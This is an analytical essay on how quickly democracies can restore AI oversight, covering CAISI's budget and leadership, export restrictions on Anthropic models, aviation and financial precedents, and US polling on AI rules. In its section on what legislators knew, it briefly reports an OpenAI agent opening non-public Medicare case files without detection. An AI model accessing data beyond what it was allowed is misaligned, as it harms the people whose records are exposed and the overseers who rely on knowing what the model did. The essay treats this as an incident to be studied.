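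In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on derivatives that covered losses on mortgage investments, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. No public body had a full record of who owed what to whom in the market for these derivatives. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 21 July 2010, brought that market under federal oversight. It required traders to report their contracts and to pass many of them through clearing houses, which guarantee payment if one side defaults.

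Nine years and seven months separated the two laws. Dodd-Frank became law 22 months after AIG's rescue, and regulators began to require clearing 32 months after that, in March 2013. The securities regulator did not begin registering dealers in the derivatives it oversees until 2021. Congress restored federal oversight but did not give the states an equal role. Dodd-Frank barred them from regulating these contracts as insurance, which New York had proposed to do in 2008.

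This history gives some support to both optimists and pessimists about restoring oversight. Elected legislators undid the cut by an ordinary vote, 60 to 39 in the Senate, even though the industry had grown since. But they acted only after the crisis, too late to prevent the losses. Economists also disagree about how much the 2000 Act mattered. The majority on the official inquiry into the crisis concluded that over-the-counter derivatives contributed significantly to it, while Peter Wallison, a dissenting member, blamed government housing policy.

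A single success also cannot show how often oversight is restored. Cuts that nobody reverses attract less attention, partly because many of them did no harm. Restoration can be quicker when a court forces it. After the *State Farm* ruling, the Department of Transportation issued a new passive-restraint rule within three years of dropping the old one, which had never taken effect. A court can do this only when an agency has broken the law, so it can do little when oversight is reduced lawfully.

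### Restoration time against the pace of AI

Restoring oversight requires time to notice a danger, decide what to do and rebuild the means of doing it. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines give a rough idea of how long the rebuilding could take. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor, which would have to report at least every six months. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first report could arrive about two years after enactment, not counting the time needed to license an auditor. Congress would first have to pass the bill, and two of the three panellists at the December event did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year.

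AI models may change a great deal in that time. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar rate for METR's stricter measure, which requires 80 per cent success. At that rate, three years would bring nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. Over METR's longer series, from 2019 to 2025, the length doubled about every seven months, which would give roughly 35-fold growth in three years.

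| Delay | Length | Growth in task length at four months per doubling | At seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG's rescue to the Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| FRONTIER Act's enactment to a first audit report, at the outer deadlines | 24 months, plus licensing | At least 64-fold | At least 11-fold |
| Three-year freeze on state laws | 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold |
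| Revocation of Biden's order to the end of Trump's term | 48 months | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

These figures extrapolate a recent trend and are not forecasts, since developers could run short of computing power or data, or could slow down deliberately. In the spring of 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tests cannot reliably measure anything longer. Multiplying 16 hours by 512 gives about four years of full-time work, and nobody has a test for tasks that long. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and the danger a model poses does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

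Even the slower rate makes oversight harder to restore. A testing agency that closes in 2026 and reopens in 2029 with the same staff and tests will not recover its old abilities, because the models will have changed. It may need new methods that nobody was there to develop. The same growth can also make existing rules obsolete. A licensing rule written for the models of 2026 might fail to cover dangerous models in 2029, or might burden harmless ones. Rapid change is therefore a reason to make all AI rules easy to revise and to keep the people who know how to revise them.

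Some remedies can be quick, because a president can issue an order in a day and companies can act without any law. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, describes the timetable for the accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in late September. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and their independent oversight committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027. This timetable is far shorter than the FRONTIER Act's, but the accord is voluntary, and no official can force a company to keep its promises.

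Passing a new statute is the slowest step in the American examples, so a government that wants its cut in oversight to be reversible should not rely on its successors to pass one quickly. To avoid that wait, it can put an expiry date on the cut or leave officials an emergency power they can use without a new vote.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether democracies restore oversight by listing all the cuts to oversight in a field such as finance or aviation over several decades, including forgotten ones. For each cut, they would record whether the lost function came back, how long it took, and whether serious harm came first. If most of the cuts that later proved harmful were reversed before large losses, there would be a strong case for optimism. Nobody can do this for AI yet, because the oldest cuts are less than two years old.

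A rule may stay repealed even when later majorities could restore it, because they may be content without it. The clearest sign of lock-in would be a majority that tries to restore oversight and cannot. If the new Congress passes a reporting duty and Trump vetoes it, or if 56 senators vote for one and a filibuster stops it, there will be a public record of what blocked it. If Democrats never bring such a bill to a vote, their inaction will be better evidence of their preferences than of a legal obstacle.

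Evidence on how quickly oversight can be restored could come sooner. A government could rehearse a restoration by giving officials an invented incident and timing how long they take to recognise it, find a legal power to act and assemble a team that can test the model. Developers could report how quickly the relevant abilities of their models are growing. If the rehearsal took eighteen months and models were likely to gain the dangerous ability in twelve, that cut in oversight would fail the reversibility test, even if the next majority wanted to undo it.

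## What capacity governments have kept

How quickly a government could restore oversight depends largely on the capacity it has kept. If it still has skilled testers and the legal power to stop a model, it may only have to decide to use them. In late 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union each still had a public body that examines frontier models, but these bodies differ greatly in what they can see, judge and stop.

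### Three testing bodies compared

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts the budget of the American centre, CAISI, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer, reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer uses a larger figure for CAISI's budget, about $15 million, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

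The EU's AI Office is harder to compare. It belongs to the European Commission, which pays for it out of the general EU budget and also has it promote European AI. In 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff. The office's main advantage is the Commission's legal power under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

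| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements (November 2026) | Voluntary agreements (2026) | Legal right (since August 2026) |
| Expertise | Published a 21-page assessment of a Chinese model (July 2026) | Found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their own safety documents (2026) | Can also call on a panel of independent scientists |
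| Authority over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can restrict or withdraw models and impose fines (since August 2026) |
| Money per year | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan (2026) | About $80–90 million (2026) | Part of the general EU budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number (2026) | More than three times the American number (2026) | More than 125, on all its tasks (2025) |
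| Independence from politicians | White House plans to take over three senior officials (October 2026) | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister (2026) | Part of the Commission |

The British institute has achieved a lot through skill and goodwill. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that CAISI found. But if a developer refused to fix a vulnerability, the institute would have to persuade a minister to act, and the minister would have to find a law that applied. The AI Office has had legal powers for four months, but it doesn't yet have enough skilled testers to use them.

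The table omits the ability to rebuild because it depends on individuals. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. People like him could train recruits if Congress provided the money. But the office is so small that a handful of resignations could remove most of the people who could train them.

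### CAISI in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The new names suggest different priorities, but they are poor evidence of lost capacity because testers can run the same tests under any name. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it remains the best funded of its kind.

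CAISI's changes of leadership matter more. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to AP, and since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has doubled as acting director. In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The deletion makes the agreements harder for outsiders to follow, though it does not cancel them.

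The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the 2 June executive order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The Journal expected internal testing to continue, and Transformer's two sources later said that it had.

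The pause had at least one exception. On 17 July CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The assessment found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI finished the work 22 days after the model's release, which is good evidence that its testers are still competent. It is not evidence of access, because the testers did not need the developer's permission. The publication of this assessment makes AP's statement in November that the centre has stopped publishing its research slightly too strong. Still, on 24 November the only news item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page was this assessment of a foreign competitor's model.

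The publication halt had critics in the president's own party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, told the White House that published findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also welcomed the National Security Agency's (NSA) work on AI and wanted it to work with CAISI. The halt mainly affects people outside the executive, who can no longer check whether the testers made a mistake or whether a minister ignored them. It does not by itself stop officials from seeing a danger and acting on it.

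In October the White House moved to take over the centre's leadership. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carries a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the same two men to help manage the centre. By 8 November, two former officials had told AP that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

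Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president, and a White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Britain offers some evidence that closeness to a head of government can be useful. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister, and Transformer counts such links among the reasons the institute has influence. The risk of political interference is greater in Washington because the centre has no permanent director to defend an unwelcome finding and may not be free to publish it.

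### How much money the centre has

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. Congress appropriated $10 million for 2026. A federal fund for modernising government technology also lent the centre $10 million over two years, and Transformer includes half of that loan in its figure of about $15 million for the year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) uses a slightly higher base of $11.0 million and reports that the administration has requested $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. That would be about two and a half times the centre's present budget, which is evidence against a plan to underfund it.

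A request is only a proposal, though. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer explains that House rules limited the bill to authorising $20 million, compared with $100 million in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Such a law would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but Congress could still refuse to fund it, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment.

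CAISI also draws on NIST's other laboratories, so their budgets matter too. Congress rejected deep cuts for 2026 and gave NIST's laboratory programmes $843.9 million, 1.6 per cent less than the year before. For 2027, the administration asked for $729.2 million, and the House version of the budget provides $725.4 million. NIST says it would protect AI work from the cut. If it does, CAISI could grow while funding for the measurement science it draws on falls by about one-seventh.

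### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Lutnick sent the company a letter restricting both. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, according to S&P Global (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick later announced he had withdrawn the controls.

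The American government had no licensing system for AI, but it could take two of the world's most capable models off the market with one letter, using a law written for other purposes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for chip shipments to China, but never so broadly.

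Export law affected American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept selling the same models in the United States. The White House relied on persuasion with OpenAI. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked the company to restrict its next model to government-approved users. Persuasion may work with a company that wants good relations with the president, but it is a weak safeguard against one that does not.

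It is less clear what the government knew when it acted. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Chris Fall, who led CAISI at the time, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards before Lutnick sent the letter.

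Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Congress a different account in July. He would not confirm the report about Jassy but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, though the law did not require such a review. The Energy Department, which has experts on nuclear weapons, would normally have reviewed an application for an export licence.

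These accounts can both be true. CAISI may have tested the models and passed on its results, and the decision-makers may have given more weight to a warning from Amazon or to their own distrust of Anthropic. Publishing the test results would help settle the matter, but the department has released neither the letter nor its reasons. The public has instead learned about CAISI's view from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* states that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, a weakness in the original safeguards does not explain the restriction well. But Anthropic, as the company being tested, had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable verdict, and the researchers may have reached it only after the restriction.

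CyberScoop reports that Anthropic trained new filters to block the techniques in Amazon's report and that CAISI stress-tested the filters before the models returned. The centre may have contributed more to lifting the restriction than to imposing it. Amazon's warning shows that fire alarm oversight can work, since an outsider noticed something and the government could respond. But someone still had to judge whether the alarm was genuine, and Amazon was not neutral because it had its own commercial interests in AI.

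S&P Global reports that by July the bureau that holds the power had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that the bureau's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and on 23 November it put Megaspeed on the blacklist. If companies can influence which cases the bureau pursues, a larger budget will not fix its enforcement.

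### What the Boeing 737 MAX inquiries found

The official inquiries into the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes explain how the aviation regulator, the FAA, came to depend on Boeing's knowledge. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf across the company's aircraft, supervised by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

The flight-control software at the centre of both crashes could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. In its early safety assessment, Boeing assumed that the software would move that part by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the software could act repeatedly on a signal from a single faulty sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, reported in October 2019 that the FAA was too little involved and knew too little about the software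 to assess independently whether Boeing had tested it properly.

The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which its Democratic majority published in September 2020, found a conflict of interest in letting Boeing employees act for the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the result, and the committee found that none of them had told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

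A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and recommended improving delegation instead of ending it. No aviation agency could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight. These conclusions are compatible if delegating work to Boeing's employees was a smaller problem than the FAA's shortage of people who could tell when to check that work themselves.

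Poor knowledge only partly explains the FAA's failures on the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, the agency's own analysts estimated that the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Hiring more engineers would not have been enough, because the FAA already had this serious warning from its own staff before the second crash, in March 2019.

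The comparison with AI is imperfect. The FAA must approve every new type of airliner, and it could take work back from Boeing whenever it chose. CAISI has less power, because it can examine an American model before release only if the developer agrees. But more outsiders examine a frontier model. Amazon and the British institute both looked for flaws in Anthropic's safeguards, whereas hardly anybody outside Boeing understood the flight-control software before the first crash.

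An agency that depends on others for its knowledge can act too strictly as well as too leniently. The FAA left a dangerous aircraft in service, while the Commerce Department may have withdrawn two models from every customer worldwide because of weaknesses that Anthropic describes as minor and common to other models. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the department stopped a real danger or disrupted thousands of businesses unnecessarily.

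### Capacity lost or capacity moved

Weakening CAISI need not weaken the state if another agency takes over its work. The June executive order gives much of the work of assessing models' hacking abilities to the NSA, which has far more money than CAISI and some of the government's best cybersecurity experts. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A government may reasonably decide that an intelligence agency should handle dangerous hacking techniques in secret.

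The new arrangement has gaps, however. The order's classified tests cover cyber abilities, so they don't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can also decline to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing system.

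MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and, generally, to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing them. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Government capacity would therefore matter even more, because a shortage of testers would let models through unexamined. In November, Senate appropriators proposed extra money and staffing protections for the civilian cybersecurity agency, which helps defend hospitals and power grids.

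On the evidence so far, the United States has kept much of its expertise and found it has more authority than most people assumed. It has lost some independence and a good deal of openness. It may also have lost part of its ability to find and stop a dangerous model, but the government has not released the facts needed to tell.

| What to check | Finding that would suggest reorganisation | Finding that would suggest loss |
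|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Another agency now runs the tests that CAISI dropped, including tests for biological and chemical risks | Fewer models get a government test, or whole kinds of risk go untested |
| Use of knowledge | Dated records show that officials had test results and considered them before restricting Mythos and Fable | Officials decided on an outside warning and asked for tests afterwards |
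| Independence | Staff have reported a serious flaw in an American model to Congress, even in secret | Superiors have altered or blocked such a report |
| People | The centre gets a permanent director and replaces the testers it loses | Posts stay empty and experienced testers leave |
| Money | Congress provides something close to the $28 million request | The budget falls back to $10 million when the loan runs out |

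From January 2027 the chairs of the relevant congressional committees can request most of these records and examine the classified ones in closed session. The records from the days before 12 June would be the most useful to read first, because they would show whether anyone with the power to stop the models had read CAISI's results.

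## What voters and legislators knew and wanted

Few voters or legislators have seen CAISI's test results, but pollsters have asked Americans about AI rules many times since 2025. If a cut in oversight needs informed consent, it matters whether people wanted less regulation and how much they knew when pollsters asked them.

### Who wanted less regulation

Few Americans told pollsters that they wanted less regulation of AI. The clearest evidence is a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Only 8 per cent said too much. Among Republicans, 9 per cent said too much, although another 31 per cent said about the right amount.

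Other pollsters asked different questions and mostly found that majorities favoured caution. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, asked about strict regulation shortly before the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state laws. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which people had to choose between safety rules and speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

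| Survey | When and whom | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Los Angeles Times (AP-NORC) | Published October 2026, adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025, adults | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
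| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 58% | 66% | 54% |

Republican politicians who loosened the rules were therefore going further than most of their own voters wanted. They have a good claim to consent on one point, the repeal of Biden's AI order. The 2024 Republican platform promised the repeal, so anyone who voted for Trump could have known about it, and he carried it out on his first day in office. But the platform did not mention overriding state AI laws.

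Many people held opinions on regulation without following the subject. In Annenberg's survey, 24 per cent had heard little or nothing about AI. But ignorance does not seem to explain the demand for rules. Among heavy users of AI, 63 per cent said the government had done too little, compared with 71 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, likewise found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. Even people who know about AI may not know about AI law, however, and someone who told Annenberg that the government had done too little may never have heard of Biden's order or its repeal.

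Many people who want regulation also doubt that the government can provide it. In a February 2026 survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on the same survey, shows that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans. Some of them may have been judging the Trump administration rather than government in general. In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 per cent wanted the government to do it.

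### How the wording changes the answer

In several polls, majorities chose caution even when told of a possible drawback. Gallup mentioned slower development in its question. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that about eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority favoured stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

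People will endorse both speed and caution when a question does not make them choose. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed thought the country must develop AI faster than China, yet people also wanted development to slow down.

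The questions that mentioned a drawback did not specify its size. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a week or of ten years. They also described the benefit in attractive terms. "Rules for AI safety and data security" sounds better than a licence that costs millions of dollars per model. The surveys show that people will accept an unspecified drawback in exchange for unspecified protection, which is weaker than support for any particular law.

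The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much a survey's wording can matter. The institute, which campaigns on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June through panels that people volunteer to join. Support for oversight was 59 per cent on a question about national-security testing of the most capable models, and 78 per cent on a question that offered a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons, a goal few people would oppose.

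The institute also asked about banning local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. The ban was chosen by 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but by 38 per cent when the alternative was one whose AI systems had to meet safety standards. The ban was described identically both times, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure.

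Two campaigns with opposite aims polled voters in the same week of November 2025. TechNet, an industry group that wanted a single national AI policy, surveyed 1,978 registered voters and found that 75 per cent wanted one (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). Demand Progress, which opposed overriding state laws, surveyed 2,257 likely voters (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports from that second poll that 56 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to stop Republicans from blocking state AI rules. In an earlier TechNet poll, 76 per cent preferred a national policy "after learning about AI development laws" from information TechNet had chosen (*National AI Attitudes Toplines Document*, 2025).

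Both November results can be true, because a person can want one national rule and also object to stopping the states before Congress has passed it. When the AI Policy Institute offered that position as an option, 50 per cent of respondents chose to let states regulate AI until Congress acts. Another 20 per cent would let states regulate it indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar them from doing so. Only 20 per cent of Republicans wanted to bar them.

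The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered no national rules in return, so it resembled the least popular of these options. The FRONTIER Act does offer some, but it is unknown whether voters would think the exchange fair. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI, 33 per cent were unsure.

### What the November exit poll measured

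In its 2026 midterm exit poll, NBC News asked voters how much data centres had affected their choice for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent called them crucial and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Lau and colleagues describe this as a finding about AI and data centres. They write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, although it is unclear what form that mandate takes.

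In other polls, AI seemed to matter little to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an NBC poll from October in which 3 per cent named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found after the election that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

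The questions explain much of the difference. A voter who cares most about prices, then corruption, then data centres can call all three major factors. If a pollster lets her name only one, she will say prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the same pattern from the network's exit poll, in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, but they were not the most important issue.

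Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting AI regulated. A law that made developers report safety incidents, for example, would not reduce noise or the price of electricity. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

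Opposition to local data centres has grown without a clear change in views on AI regulation. Between Annenberg's early 2026 and summer surveys, opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The two opinions are still related, since CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby.

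Voters could not easily express a preference on AI policy through their vote for Congress. Most Republicans told CBS News they opposed a local data centre, but still voted mainly for Republicans. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and the Senate candidate Ken Paxton had both turned against data centres before they lost, so voters there were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of data centres. Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. In the AP-NORC survey, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

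The local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted. Mills counts 41 of them, and the side opposed to development won 40 (Reason counts 39). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. People answered a single question and would live near the result, so their votes are much closer to informed consent than a vote for Congress is. But they voted only on where companies may build data centres, and had no say on whether AI developers must test the models that run there.

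### What legislators could know

Some legislators may not have known about the ten-year moratorium when they voted for it. In May 2025 the House passed the budget bill that contained it by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. Senators voted on the moratorium separately, so on the consent view their vote is much better evidence of what legislators wanted than the House's vote.

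Legislators need to know what AI systems have been doing, as well as what a bill says. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. Australian ministers would therefore have made any decision about AI in July or August without this information.

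The delay had two causes that need different remedies. From June to August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A law requiring companies to report incidents within, for example, 15 days of discovering them would not have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have. From August to September, OpenAI knew but the government did not, and a reporting deadline could have shortened that period a lot. One case cannot show how common such delays are, partly because nobody can count the incidents that companies have not discovered or disclosed.

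American legislators had similar gaps in their knowledge, and they lost one source of information when CAISI's public reports stopped. Lau and colleagues describe a new bipartisan House caucus of more than two dozen members, who plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out what caused AI incidents. These contacts give them no legal right to information. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for mandatory incident reporting, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand such reporting.

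### What campaign money can show

Companies and investors also spent money to influence who would make these decisions. According to Mills, the political network Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both figures are amounts the groups raised or expected, not what they spent on particular races.

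MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements that mentioned data centres. Candidates of both parties were using these advertisements to attack data centres, so the total does not measure the industry's spending.

The effect of campaign spending on election results is hard to measure because donors give more to candidates who already look likely to win. The economist Steven Levitt partly addressed this problem in 1994 by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that changes in their spending had very little effect on the vote. His study covers House elections from before the internet, so spending could have larger effects today, especially in primaries where few voters know the candidates.

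Money can also buy attention without changing any votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. The experiment does not show that legislators then do what donors ask.

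Donors may have influence without spending anything. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) argue that a group can sway a legislator by threatening to fund her opponent. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so campaign records don't show it. Leading the Future's $100 million could therefore have made some legislators more cautious even in places where the group bought no advertisements.

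Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates in November. The industry's money may still have had an effect, because the candidates might have done worse without it. Victories would also have been weak evidence of influence, since a group that supports both parties will usually have helped some winners. To show influence over policy, researchers would need evidence of what legislators would otherwise have done, such as drafts of the same bill from before and after they met donors.

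### What people think after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Unlike an ordinary poll, the survey presented arguments for and against a proposal before asking for a verdict. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 59 to 69 per cent agreed with arguments against regulation, such as the danger of stifling innovation, and 77 to 84 per cent agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. After considering both sides, 79 per cent supported government certification of AI, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats.

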